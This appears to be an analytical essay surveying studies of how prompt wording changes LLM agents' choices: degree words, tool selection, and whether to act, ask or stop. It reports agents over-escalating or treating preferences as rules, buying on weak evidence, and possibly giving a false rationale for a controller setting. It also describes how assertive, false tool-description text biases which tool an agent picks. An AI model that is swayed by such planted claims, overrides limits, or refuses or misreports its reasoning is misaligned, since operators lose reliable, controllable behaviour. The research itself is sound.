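An agent that moves video to the regional site after the wording changes from "acceptable" to "prefer" is following the instruction. If the operator instead changes "Prefer regional placement" to "CRITICAL: prefer regional placement", the same choices still comply under the strict rule. An agent that now refuses to use the edge when the regional site is full has treated a preference as an obligation.

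This distinction is less clear with the head-start version of "prefer". People use emphasis to show how much something matters, and a model could reasonably respond to "strongly prefer" with a larger bonus. In the example, that might justify accepting a regional latency of 45 milliseconds instead of 25, but not leaving the video unplaced.

Stronger wording does not always make models more obedient. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models kept to a constraint in the system prompt when a user's request conflicted with it. Across 99 scenarios, average compliance was 78.3% with a simple constraint, 93.2% with one that more explicitly rejected attempts to override it, and 85.0% with the strictest version. Between the second version and the strictest, DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen 3 235B rose from 70.6% to 82.0%. An operator who strengthens the wording of a rule after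 every mistake could therefore make some models less compliant.

Phrases unrelated to the task can also determine which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models pairs of harmless, contradictory instructions, such as to use only bullet points and to use none. They put a phrase before the second instruction and recorded which instruction the model followed. They used 50 pairs and 400 phrases. The phrases, averaging eight words, included claims of authority, pleas of urgency and appeals to friendship.

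Without a phrase, the models tried to follow both instructions 87% of the time and followed only the second 4% of the time. Adding a phrase raised the latter figure to 47%. Nonsense text in the same position raised it to 26%, so part of the increase did not come from the phrases' meaning. The 21-point gap between the phrases and the nonsense text is a better estimate of what that meaning added.

Some of the phrases were themselves instructions about priority, such as "Make this the sole focus right now". Following those is plain obedience. Others only appealed to a debt, such as "I've been patient and understanding with you." The two types had these effects:

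| Model | Direct instruction to prioritise | Appeal to a debt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 71.6% | 80.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 57.6% | 57.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 42.0% |

The appeals worked at least as well as the direct instructions in every model, although most of the differences were small. This result is hard to explain as obedience, because a reminder of someone's patience gives no reason to use bullet points.

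Geng and colleagues put everything into a single user message with no system prompt, and there was no reason to prioritise either instruction. A model that chooses between equal instructions based on tone might not do so when a clear policy favours one option. However, their experiment suggests that urgent or personal language in an operator's request could influence a placement that the system prompt leaves open.

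Such language also reaches agents through tool descriptions. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two tools that did the same thing. They changed only one tool's description and counted how often the model used each tool correctly. Order alone had a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80% of cases and the second in 14%, so the researchers ran every case in both orders.

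One edit to a tool's description added that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool 7.5 times as often as the original, and Qwen2.5-7B used it 7.8 times as often. With only the claim about effectiveness, the ratios were 4.4 and 3.2, and with only the instruction, they were 3.0 and 2.0. When Faghih and colleagues compared nine types of edit across ten models, o4-mini reacted most strongly to the assertive one, using the edited tool about 17 times as often as the competing ones.

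The instruction to call a tool whenever possible expresses a preference, and an agent would be right to follow it if the operator had put it in the system prompt. Here it appeared in the tool's description, which the tool's supplier normally writes, and the claim that the tool was more effective was false. GPT-4.1 also used a tool four times as often when its description merely said that the function was "actively maintained", which is not an instruction.

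These ratios measure how models break ties. The two tools were identical, so the decision margin was close to zero once the order was balanced, and choosing the edited tool did not harm the task. In the video example, the default favours the edge site by 20 milliseconds. The experiment does not show whether an assertive phrase could overcome a real difference like this one.

### What happens inside the model

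All of these studies changed the input and observed the output, so they show that a word affected a choice but not how. Geng and colleagues describe the mechanism as an open question. Park and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them especially sensitive to words such as "must", but did not test this. They recommend examining the models' internal activity, for instance by tracing which groups of artificial neurons respond to obligation words and how those responses affect the answer.

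The word "prefer" could move the video in at least two ways. It might directly raise the score of the token "regional", whatever the model writes beforehand. Or it might change the written reasoning, perhaps by leading the model to compare costs before latencies, and that reasoning might then produce the choice. The difference matters because Jiang and colleagues diagnosed their agent by reading its reasoning. If the word acts directly on the choice, that reasoning could be plausible yet have had little influence on the placement.

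It is also unclear whether longer reasoning helps a model discount a supplier's boasts. The model most sensitive to assertive descriptions, o4-mini, was built for reasoning. Faghih and colleagues raise the possibility that reasoning amplifies this sensitivity, but one model is not enough to establish that.

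## How degree words become numeric settings

"Prefer" and "must" help an agent choose between listed options, but many tools take a number, such as the share of capacity reserved for a service. An instruction to "slightly increase" that share leaves the model to choose the number. An experiment published in May 2026 measured how Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, turns such words into numbers. Ten degree words from "slightly" to "drastically" produced only five typical settings. When the model was given the current setting, that setting affected its choice far more than the degree word did.

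### Three ways to read "slightly"

A degree word leaves open both the size of a change and what the size is measured against. If x is the current share, written as a fraction, an increase could follow at least three rules:

- **Add a fixed amount:** x + a
- **Raise the share in proportion:** x(1 + r)
- **Fill part of the remaining room:** x + f(1 − x)

The table shows the new share under each rule, with a at 0.05 and both r and f at 0.2.

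| Starting share | Add 5 points | Raise by a fifth | Fill a fifth of the remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 12% | 28% |
| 50% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 89% | 94% | Impossible | 91.2% |

Any of these rules could pass for a slight increase when the share starts at 50%, but the last one nearly triples a share of 10%, and few operators would call that slight. An agent that always applies the same rule for "slightly" could therefore still surprise its operator in some states of the system.

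### Ten words and one tool

In the May 2026 experiment, the model controlled the share of resources that a simulated system devoted to innovation. Each request told it to increase that share and included one degree word: slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly, moderately, considerably, substantially, significantly, dramatically or drastically. The model's only tool took a number for the new share. Deterministic code then converted the share into an outcome in dollars, so any difference between two outcomes came from the model's choice of number.

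Only the degree word and the starting state varied. The request either omitted the current share or gave one of ten starting shares. The researcher ran every combination 30 times at temperature 0 and 30 times at temperature 0.7, which accounts for all but 20 of the 6,620 runs.

The experiment put the degree word in the request rather than the system prompt, so it most closely resembles an operator asking for a single change. A degree word in a system prompt would apply to every later request, and the experiment did not test whether the model would interpret it the same way there.

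### Five settings for ten words

When the model did not know the current share, the four weakest words ("slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly") all had a median setting of 0.50, or half of all resources. "Moderately" had a lower median than "slightly". The stronger words produced higher settings, and "dramatically" and "drastically" produced the highest. The median change in the simulated outcome ranged from about −$424,000 for "moderately" to about −$675,000 for "dramatically" and "drastically". Changing only the word therefore made a difference of about $250,000, though the dollar amounts are specific to the simulation.

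The researcher reports a Spearman rank correlation of 0.845 between the strength of the words and their settings, which means that stronger words generally got higher settings. This statistic compares only the order of the settings, not their sizes. It is 1 if every stronger word gets a higher setting, 0 if there is no tendency either way and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. It does not measure how often the model was right or whether the steps between words were even.

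A high rank correlation can also hide how many words share the same setting. Suppose that, of ten words ordered from weakest to strongest, the first four get the same setting, the fifth gets a lower one, and the other five are in the right order except that the seventh ties with the eighth and the ninth with the tenth. This hypothetical pattern has only five distinct settings and one word clearly out of place, yet its rank correlation is 0.84.

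I would not read too much into the 0.50, because a request to slightly increase an unknown quantity has no correct absolute answer. Setting the share to 0.50 would be a huge increase from 10% and a cut from 75%. As the researcher suggests, the model may have chosen the midpoint as a noncommittal answer, or because 50% is a common default in its training data. A well-designed agent would look up the current share first.

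People distinguish at least some of the merged words. In *Evaluating Qualifiers in Rating Scales*, Earp, Fox and Kaplan (2019) asked online participants to rate common qualifiers from 0 to 100 by how much each one meant. The median was 18 for "slightly", 31 for "mildly", 42 for "somewhat" and 51.5 for "moderately". Ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 14 to 21 points, so two people could easily disagree about whether "mildly" is more than "slightly". Rating a word is also a different task from setting a budget, but the model put "moderately" below "slightly", while the typical participant put it far above.

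Other models have also had trouble with weak degree words. Gao, Ding and Liu (2025), in *MASP*, gave 11 models statements such as that a 120-centimetre plant is tall and an 80-centimetre one short, then asked whether a plant of some other height was "very tall" or "slightly tall". Models and people both required more height for "very" and "extremely". For weakening words, people agreed most at around 110 centimetres and less above that, because a really tall plant is not slightly tall. The models' agreement kept rising with height. They had evidently learned that "slightly" lowers the threshold for "tall", but not that it also sets an upper limit. A managing agent with the same gap might accept an increase that is much too large as "slight".

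### The starting share changes what a word does

Once the request included the current share, the choice of word mattered less as that share rose. At 75%, all ten words had the same median setting. An operator who tested "slightly" against "drastically" at only one share could therefore be misled, because the wording would appear to matter at 10% but not at 75%.

The researcher measured the influence of the starting share and of the word with Kruskal–Wallis tests, which rank all the results and check whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. An effect size called epsilon-squared gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups. Grouping the runs by starting share gave an epsilon-squared of 0.782, and grouping them by word gave 0.079.

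These figures come from two separate tests, each of which ignores the other factor, so they can't be added to show that state and wording together explain 86% of the variation. Neither test measures the interaction between state and wording, which is the main finding here. The word matters at a starting share of 10% but not at 75%. Adding the figures would also require every word to have equally many results at every starting share, but at 89% most of the strong words produced hardly any settings to rank.

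The ratio of about ten to one depends on which words and starting shares the researcher chose, so it doesn't mean that state is ten times as important as wording in general. If the ranked quantity is the final setting, the design also guarantees part of the effect of state, because any increase from 75% must end above 75%, whatever the word. Starting shares between 40% and 60% would probably have given a smaller figure for state.

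In the published results, the model typically raised innovation's share by 16.4, 13.6 and 9.4 percentage points from starting shares of 18%, 32% and 53%. The researcher suggests that irregular inputs led to irregular outputs, since round starting shares of 10%, 25% and 50% tended to give round settings of 15%, 30% and 60%. More specifically, the model may have cut every other share by a fifth and added the difference to innovation, since all the shares had to total 100%. Each of the three irregular increases is exactly a fifth of the other shares combined: 0.2 × 82 = 16.4, 0.2 × 68 = 13.6 and 0.2 × 47 = 9.4. The settings from 10% and 25% do not fit that rule but do fit adding 5 points. The model may therefore have switched between rules depending on the starting number, but this evidence is only suggestive because the examples may involve different words.

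### "Dramatically" and "drastically" at 89%

With only 11 points of room left, the choice of word determined whether the model did anything at all. These are the results at temperature 0, with 30 runs for each word:

| Word | Runs with no change | What happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly, moderately | 0 of 30 each | A small increase |
| Considerably, substantially, significantly | 30 of 30 each | – |
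| Dramatically | 29 of 30 | An increase in one run |
| Drastically | 2 of 30 | A median setting of 91.2% |

When the model made no change, it wrote a reply instead of calling the tool, usually stating that the shares had to add up to 100%. This was sensible, because a share already at 89% can't be increased considerably. Whether an agent should stop and ask in such cases is separate from how it picks a number.

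The contrast between "dramatically" and "drastically" is much harder to defend, because most English speakers would treat them as near-synonyms. The researcher proposes that the model interpreted "drastically" as "as much as possible", which it can always do, and describes the resulting settings as close to the ceiling. The median does not fit this very well. It is only 2.2 points above the starting share and leaves 8.8 points unused, so the model stopped far short of the maximum unless some other limit applied. The increase is again exactly a fifth of the remaining room, so the model may have applied its usual rule under "drastically" and identified the conflict under "dramatically". Whatever the reason, replacing "dramatically" with "drastically" took the model from almost never acting to almost always acting, which an operator would not expect from the words' meanings.

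### The effect of temperature

Raising the temperature made individual settings more variable but left the overall pattern much the same:

| Measure | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Different medians for ten words, current share unknown | 5 | 6 |
| Rank correlation, current share unknown | 0.845 | 0.834 |
| Effect size for state divided by that for word | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Average width of the middle half of settings, current share known | 0.4 points | 1.5 points |
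| Combinations with more than one setting, current share known | 24% | 69% |
| Runs with no change at 89% | 121 of 300 | 103 of 300 |

Always taking the most likely token therefore did not cause the words to merge. If temperature 0 had hidden a finer scale, random sampling might have revealed some of it, but sampling added only one more median. Even at temperature 0, four of the ten words produced more than one setting over 30 identical runs when the current share was unknown.

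### Words with an exact answer in the data

Unlike "slightly", a superlative such as "lowest" has an exact answer once the state of the system is known. To find the machine with the lowest memory use, the model only has to read the right figure from the data. Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026), in *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, tested how well small models do this. They gave ten models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 716 requests to place services on a cluster of six machines, along with a snapshot of the cluster's state. The models had to turn each request into precise requirements that software could enforce.

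The measure was F1, which combines the share of the model's requirements that were correct with the share of the correct requirements it found. A perfect score is 1. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, the four models in the two best families scored between 0.919 and 0.997 when the request stated a threshold, such as "at least 4 CPU cores". They scored between 0.688 and 0.739 when the request used a superlative and the model had to look up the number.

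One request was for the machine with the lowest current memory use, which was 34.27%. Qwen3.5-9B found the right machine but copied its storage figure, 18.0%, and so set a memory limit of 18% that no machine in the cluster could meet. A value counted as an error even if only its last digit was wrong, and all the requests used the same snapshot. Larger models may do much better. Even so, the drop in scores shows that replacing a vague word with one that has a definite answer does not by itself produce the right number.

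### One model and one simulated task

The degree-word experiment tested one model on one synthetic task, and only with instructions to increase a setting. Instructions such as "slightly decrease" might behave differently. The experiment also had no human baseline, so it cannot show whether people given the same tool would also have merged the four weakest words. The rating study is only a partial substitute for that baseline.

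The study also lacks a condition with no degree word, which would have been easy to add. The published results therefore don't show whether the four weak words affected the setting. They had no effect if a plain request to "increase innovation" would also have produced 0.50, but each lowered the setting by 0.20 if that request would have produced 0.70.

The researcher planned to repeat the test on other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, but no replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) provide the closest evidence in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. They asked 19 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, to turn eleven probability words into numbers from 0 to 100. On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people do, but their numbers were mostly higher. The gap was largest for "possible", at about 51 for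 the models and 37 for people.

Petridis and colleagues also tested each model's consistency by giving it a number, asking for a word to describe that number, and then asking in a separate query what number the word meant. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15.0 points on average, the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 6.0 points, and GPT-5.5 by 4.5 points. Always answering 50 would have given an error of about 25. Haiku is one of the less consistent models on this test, so the merging in the allocation task could well be milder in stronger models. But this test covered only vocabulary, with no tool to call and no system to change, and the allocation task shows how much a system's state can alter a word's effect.

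Asking for an explanation generally made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. An operator who replaces one model with another might therefore get different numbers from the same instruction, even if both models explain their choices.

### Changing a controller's style through its prompt

In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) used real equipment to test the effects of wording. GPT-4o regulated the temperature of a miniature greenhouse, a box of 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres with a live plant inside. The model set a 100-watt heater to a level between 0 and 1 and turned a fan, the main means of cooling, on or off.

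One version of the prompt stressed that the greenhouse should match the target temperature "exactly". The other made "minimal usage of the fan" the first priority and accuracy the second. This version changed the degree word, but it also added a new goal and ranked it above the old one.

Every type of controller ran the fan less under the second prompt, but by different amounts, which the paper shows only in charts. GPT-4o on its own, or with a database of past runs, changed little because it had already used the fan sparingly. The versions that could use a prediction program to simulate several settings before choosing one cut their fan use more, but they also strayed further from the target when it fell and the greenhouse needed cooling. As in the allocation task, how much the wording mattered depended on the state of the system, since a rule against using the fan does no harm while the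 greenhouse needs heat.

One printed decision shows how such a priority can affect a setting it does not mention. The greenhouse was at 27 °C, the target was 30 °C, and the prompt put minimal fan use first. The prediction program gave these results with the fan off:

| Heater level | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.80 °C |
| 0.5 | 28.43 °C |
| 0.8 | 28.93 °C |
| 1 | 30.08 °C |

GPT-4o set the heater to 0.8. The paper's summary of the evidence wrongly describes this as the setting closest to 30 °C. Full heat would have missed the target by 0.08 degrees, while 0.8 missed it by 1.07. The model's stated reason was that full heat could overshoot and require cooling in the next step. If that was the real reason, an instruction about the fan lowered the heater setting and left the greenhouse a degree too cold. It is equally possible that the model misread a number and gave a plausible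 but false reason for its choice.

The study gives good evidence that an operator can change such a controller's behavior by rewriting a sentence, but weaker evidence about how much accuracy is lost. A companion paper on the same greenhouse, *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025), reports that the LLM controller used the heater and fan considerably less under such a prompt without tracking the target significantly worse. It also notes that the temperature sensor was accurate only to within half a degree, which makes it hard to say that any controller was better than the others.

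## How wording moves the choice between acting, asking and stopping

After a managing agent chooses a repair or a placement, it still has to decide whether to carry it out, ask a person first or leave the system alone. Wording can change that decision even if the plan stays the same. The evidence comes from seven studies of shopping, office work, chat and simple choices. None tested a managing agent, so they apply only by analogy, some more closely than others.

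### The threshold for acting

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, treat the choice as a comparison of costs. Asking costs c_ℓ, the labour of the person who answers. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong. An agent whose probability of being right is p should act when

(1 − p) × c_w < c_ℓ, which is the same as p > 1 − c_ℓ/c_w

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the threshold for acting. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking a question, the agent should act only when it is more than 75% sure.

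In an invented example, a cloud service is running slowly and an agent is considering a restart. An engineer needs 10 minutes to deal with a question and 40 minutes to clean up after a mistaken restart. An instruction can change either cost as the agent understands it:

| Added instruction | Mistake | Question | Threshold | If 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 min | 10 min | 75% | Ask | Act | Act |
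| "Avoid needless restarts at busy times" | 100 min | 10 min | 90% | Ask | Ask | Act |
| "Don't page engineers about minor faults" | 40 min | 20 min | 50% | Act | Act | Act |

An agent restarts the service under all three prompts when it is 95% sure, so someone who tested only such easy cases would conclude that the wording had no effect.

If the agent stops, the loss comes from leaving the fault alone. With no added instruction, an agent that is 80% sure faces an expected loss of 8 minutes if it acts and 10 if it asks. If leaving the slowdown until morning would lose only 5 minutes, the agent should do nothing.

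Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold for acting. If the threshold is 75%, an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points will act when its true chance is 65%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared models' apparent confidence with their accuracy in 304 combinations of model and condition, and found overconfidence in 66% of them.

An action is right only if the operator would permit it, so a restart that fixes the fault is still a mistake if the operator would have forbidden it. An instruction that clarifies what the operator allows therefore changes p, while one about how bad the possible outcomes are changes the threshold.

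### Five levels of autonomy in a purchasing agent

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) gave 16 models a shopper's history, a product and a standing instruction, and asked each model how far to take the purchase. The model could recommend the product, put it in the cart, buy it, ask the shopper or stop. It made a single decision and no real order followed, so the test resembles the work of an agent that manages systems mainly in that a standing instruction set the level of autonomy.

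The instruction came in five versions. The table shows how often the models went ahead in two situations. In the favourable one, the product suited the shopper, was returnable and cost well under the shopper's limit. In the other, information about the feature the shopper cared about was missing or contradictory.

| Level | Key words | Bought, all favourable | Bought, weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
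| 1 | "if there is any doubt, ask me before purchasing" | 34% | 0% |
| 2 | "check with me first whenever you are unsure" | 63% | 0% |
| 3 | "Please complete the purchase of a suitable item for me" | 94% | 22% |
| 4 | "without checking back with me if it looks suitable" | 97% | 35% |
| 5 | "don't bother checking with me" | 97% | 36% |

The biggest jump comes between levels 2 and 3, where the request to check is removed. Telling the models not to check added only 3 points in the favourable case and about 14 on weak evidence. Deleting "check with me if unsure" because it seems obvious may therefore change the models' decisions more than adding "don't check with me".

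The models differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. At level 5, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and most of the Gemini models still held back from buying in nearly all the weak-evidence cases, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini almost always bought. When the price was 20% above the shopper's stated limit, the models bought in 0.4% of cases, and even those that had bought everything below the limit bought nothing.

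To measure the effect of rewording, Shimizu and colleagues tested the original level 4 instruction and 23 paraphrases that another model wrote. For the median model, the rate of buying on weak evidence had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across the 24 versions. Each rate is based on 30 cases, so 4 points is about one purchase. The most sensitive model had a standard deviation of 22 points.

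They also tried eight edits that should not matter, such as adding "Please" or reordering clauses. They report that these moved decisions 3.8 times less than the autonomy levels did, but that figure is a ratio of variances (0.056 to 0.015), which are in squared units. The standard deviations are about 24 points for the autonomy levels and 12 for the irrelevant edits, so the irrelevant edits had roughly half the effect.

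Irrelevant edits surprisingly score higher than full paraphrases, at 12 points compared with 4. This is most likely because the 4 is a median across models, while the 12 seems to come from an average of variances, which a few erratic models can dominate. If so, trivial edits greatly affected some models but had little effect on most.

Buying more often was not necessarily better. Fifteen people judged the same cases as if they were the shopper, and even in the favourable case they opposed an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments. In most of those 37, they wanted the agent to ask for confirmation first.

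### Stating the cost of a mistake

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking. Most prompts included a clue with a stated accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to implement it or pass the case to a person. This task is only loosely comparable to managing systems, because the model used no tools and changed nothing.

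When the prompt gave no costs, the eight models behaved as if they had very different thresholds for passing cases on. GPT-5-mini passed half of its cases on when accuracy was about 53%, and Llama 4 Maverick did so at 92%. The fitted thresholds for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were above 100%, so these models tended to pass cases on even when the prediction was almost certain to be right.

The researchers then added one sentence, which told the model that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. They tested it on two models and counted a decision as correct if the model escalated below 75% accuracy and acted above it:

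| Model and setting | Correct without the cost | Correct with the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no extended reasoning | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, extended reasoning | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 64.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Qwen hardly benefited from the sentence until it could reason at length, presumably because a model has to use the cost ratio in its reasoning to benefit from it. A model that has not been told the costs cannot know that the threshold should be 75%, so the lower scores without the sentence do not show incompetence. The sentence gave the models new information, so adding it changed the prompt's meaning rather than paraphrasing it.

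Both models started with thresholds well below 75%, so they probably gained mostly by asking more often. Llama 4 Maverick started at 92%, so the correct response to the same sentence would be to ask less often. Operators should not assume that adding a cost to the prompt makes every model more cautious.

Training made Qwen's decisions much less dependent on phrasing. After training on worked cost calculations, Qwen decided correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including those with a reworded cost sentence or costs in dollars. Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the trained model made one up and its score fell to about 84%.

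### Risky words and real consequences

There is also substantial evidence that single words matter little. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had ten models judge 156 proposed actions, such as deleting a file, moving a meeting or changing code. For each action, the model could act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The code and system scenarios cover subjects similar to those a system-managing agent handles, but they are short and invented.

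Six sets of scenarios separated risky-sounding words from real risk. In one, the action was to "permanently delete" or to "remove" a file, and the file was either a disposable cache or a finished thesis. The table gives the average change in how often the models chose to act, in percentage points and ignoring direction:

| Action | Effect of the risky word | Effect of a serious consequence |
|---|---|---|
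| Code change | 6 | 94 |
| Calendar change | 5 | 33 |
| File cleanup | 2 | 28 |
| Social media post | 7 | 11 |
| Purchase | 10 | 10 |
| Email | 1 | 1 |

The consequence mattered far more than the wording in three sets, somewhat more in one and equally in two. Pochampally's figures for how the two effects combined imply that in five of the six sets the risky word had no average effect when the consequence was trivial. When the consequence was serious, the word moved decisions by 2 to 20 points. For code, the models always made the harmless change, but made the serious one in 0% or 12% of runs, depending on the word.

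Surprisingly, the risky wording seems to have made the models slightly more willing to act, possibly because "permanently delete" sounds more like explicit permission than "remove" does. The direction of the effect varied between models, so the small averages may hide larger effects that cancelled out.

Sixteen further scenarios paraphrased others in the benchmark. On average across the ten models, the decision matched the one for the original wording in 89% of trials. Repeated trials of an unchanged prompt also agreed 89% of the time. The comparison is rough because the second figure covers all 156 scenarios, but it suggests that a typical paraphrase changed decisions no more than rerunning the same prompt would. However, in 11 of the 160 combinations of model and paraphrase, the share of runs in which the model acted changed by at least 60 percentage points.

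By contrast, every model acted far less often when the user's request did not cover the proposed action, with drops of 78 to 100 points across twelve pairs of scenarios. In one pair, the action was to move a meeting to 3 p.m., and the user had either requested that move or only asked for a review of the calendar. Three of the models also made the correct decision 97% to 100% of the time when a written policy settled the answer.

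The phrasing of the question itself had a large effect on some models. Pochampally presented the same choice in five formats, including one that restated the four options in the style of a policy. Changing the format shifted how often the model chose to act by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

Just listing "ask" as an option may also encourage asking. All ten models asked permission less often when they had to carry out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The models could still ask a question in the tool version, but it did not mention permission or show them the proposed action, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. Agents that manage systems work with tools, so the tool version better indicates how often they would ask.

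### Names in a choice about money

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested how an irrelevant detail, the user's name, affects a model's choices. The model had to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. The researchers varied the later sum in small steps and calculated the interest rate that best fitted the model's choices. They then added a sentence giving the user's name, and compared 36 names across six models.

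The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in the fitted interest rates. The name explained 0.31%, which is no more than chance would produce. The small steps make this a fairly sensitive test, because they include amounts at which a slight influence could have changed the model's answer.

The 0.31% is a share of the total variance, which was large because the models differed so much. Without the name, GPT-5 mini's choices implied a rate of 3.8% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's a rate of 11.3%. The same name effect would be a larger share of the variance if the models were more alike. The analysis leaves about 1.8% of the variance unexplained, which would include any effect confined to one model. Fish and colleagues found such an effect in Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which treated men's and women's names differently.

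Relevant additions had the expected effect. When the prompt stated the interest rate the user wanted applied, the 15 models tested chose in line with it 94% to 100% of the time.

Another of their tests is closer to a managing agent's work, because the model used tools to allocate tasks to workers over 30 rounds. The prompt asked it to balance company revenue against equal pay but didn't specify how much weight to give each. On a scale from 0 for equality to 1 for revenue, Claude 4.1 Opus scored below 0.4 in some runs and above 0.8 in the rest. When given only one of the two goals, it scored 0.97 out of 1 for achieving it. The model could evidently do the task, and its results varied between runs because the prompt left the trade-off open.

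### Studies in which small changes mattered more

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents folders of invented public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing tables or a city's budget proposals. The agents could read and write files and run code, but they handled documents rather than a technical system.

Under open prompts such as "Do what you want.", 18.7% of runs produced a file or a self-chosen task. An explicit request for a summary raised this to 86.0%. Telling the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing raised the rate only from 17% to 19% among the nine models with a like-for-like comparison. Most agents given this prompt kept reading and re-reading.

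The rewording tests covered two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with ten runs for each wording in each of four workplaces. Llama's rate of producing something ranged from 30% to 100%. It produced something in 17 of 40 runs when told "No task has been assigned to you." and in 32 of 40 when told "There is currently no task for you to complete.", although the two sentences mean nearly the same thing. The second wording gave the higher rate in all four workplaces.

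A repeat run weakens the evidence that wording caused some of the other gaps. When Kozachek and Srivastava reran one open prompt with the same wording, Llama's rate rose from 53% to 100%, as large a change as any rewording had caused. The kind of output varied less than the amount. Under every rewording, Llama wrote empty boilerplate, while Qwen wrote little but kept it consistent with the records.

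In the education workplace, Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another. The agents had no action for addressing a user, so runs in which they would have asked ended in inaction. The 6G orchestrator also had no tool for asking the operator. If an agent cannot ask, prompting it to be more cautious can only make it stop more often.

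*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chat assistants ask a clarifying question when a request lacks crucial information. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, compared with an average of 24.2% across all 25 models. Its score dropped when almost anything was added to the request, including a word limit or a line telling it to be a helpful assistant. Many system prompts contain such lines, and operators would hardly expect them to discourage questions.

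Sturgeon and colleagues did not see this sensitivity in the other models and behaviours they checked. A floor effect could explain part of the difference, since twelve of the older models scored below 10% on this behaviour and had little room to fall. The study is a loose analogy for an agent that manages systems, because a chat assistant that guesses wrong gives a poor answer but does not change any system.

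Changes to the options on offer had the largest effects. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had models and people play a game in which they picked one of several baskets of hidden prizes. Players could spend points to look inside. In half of the games testing defaults, the game first offered a default basket, which the player could accept or decline.

| Player | Average points, no default | Average points, default offered |
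|---|---|---|
| People | 160.91 | 174.92 |
| GPT-4o | 162.70 | 179.54 |
| o3-mini | 158.89 | 179.54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.26 | 179.54 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 142.95 | 179.54 |

Four models with quite different skill earned exactly the same amount on average when there was a default. Because they played matched games, the simplest explanation is that all four accepted the default every time. Cherep and colleagues conclude that such nudges influence models much more than they influence people, and that neither step-by-step reasoning nor worked examples removed the effect.

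Accepting the default was a good policy in this game because the default was always the basket with the most prizes. But the same habit could lead a model to accept a bad default. The game is only an analogy, but a managing agent would face much the same choice when using a deployment tool with one site already filled in.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from calling very different edits "wording". Sorting the results by type of edit makes them look more consistent:

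| Type of edit | Examples | Usual effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Changes what the agent should or may do | Autonomy levels, a narrower request, a named task | Large |
| Adds relevant information or an easier option | Stated costs, a stated interest rate, a default basket | Large if the model uses it |
| Rewords the same instruction | Paraphrases of "buy without checking" or "no task" | Small for most models, large for a few |
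| Adds an irrelevant detail | Names, "Please", a request to be helpful | Usually small, with erratic exceptions |

Changing "acceptable" to "prefer" belongs in the first row, so the weak effects of names and paraphrases are poor evidence that it would have no effect. The strong effects of the autonomy levels are also poor evidence that models are inconsistent, because a model that asks less after its user says not to bother checking is following instructions.

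The choice of model explains much of the remaining variation. Kozachek and Srivastava tested rewordings on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, while Fish and colleagues tested names on leading models of 2025. In DelegationBench, models that answered more consistently across repeated runs also tended to shift less between question formats (a rank correlation of −0.73). Size and quality don't fully explain the differences, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best models of its time, yet changes in wording easily made it ask less.

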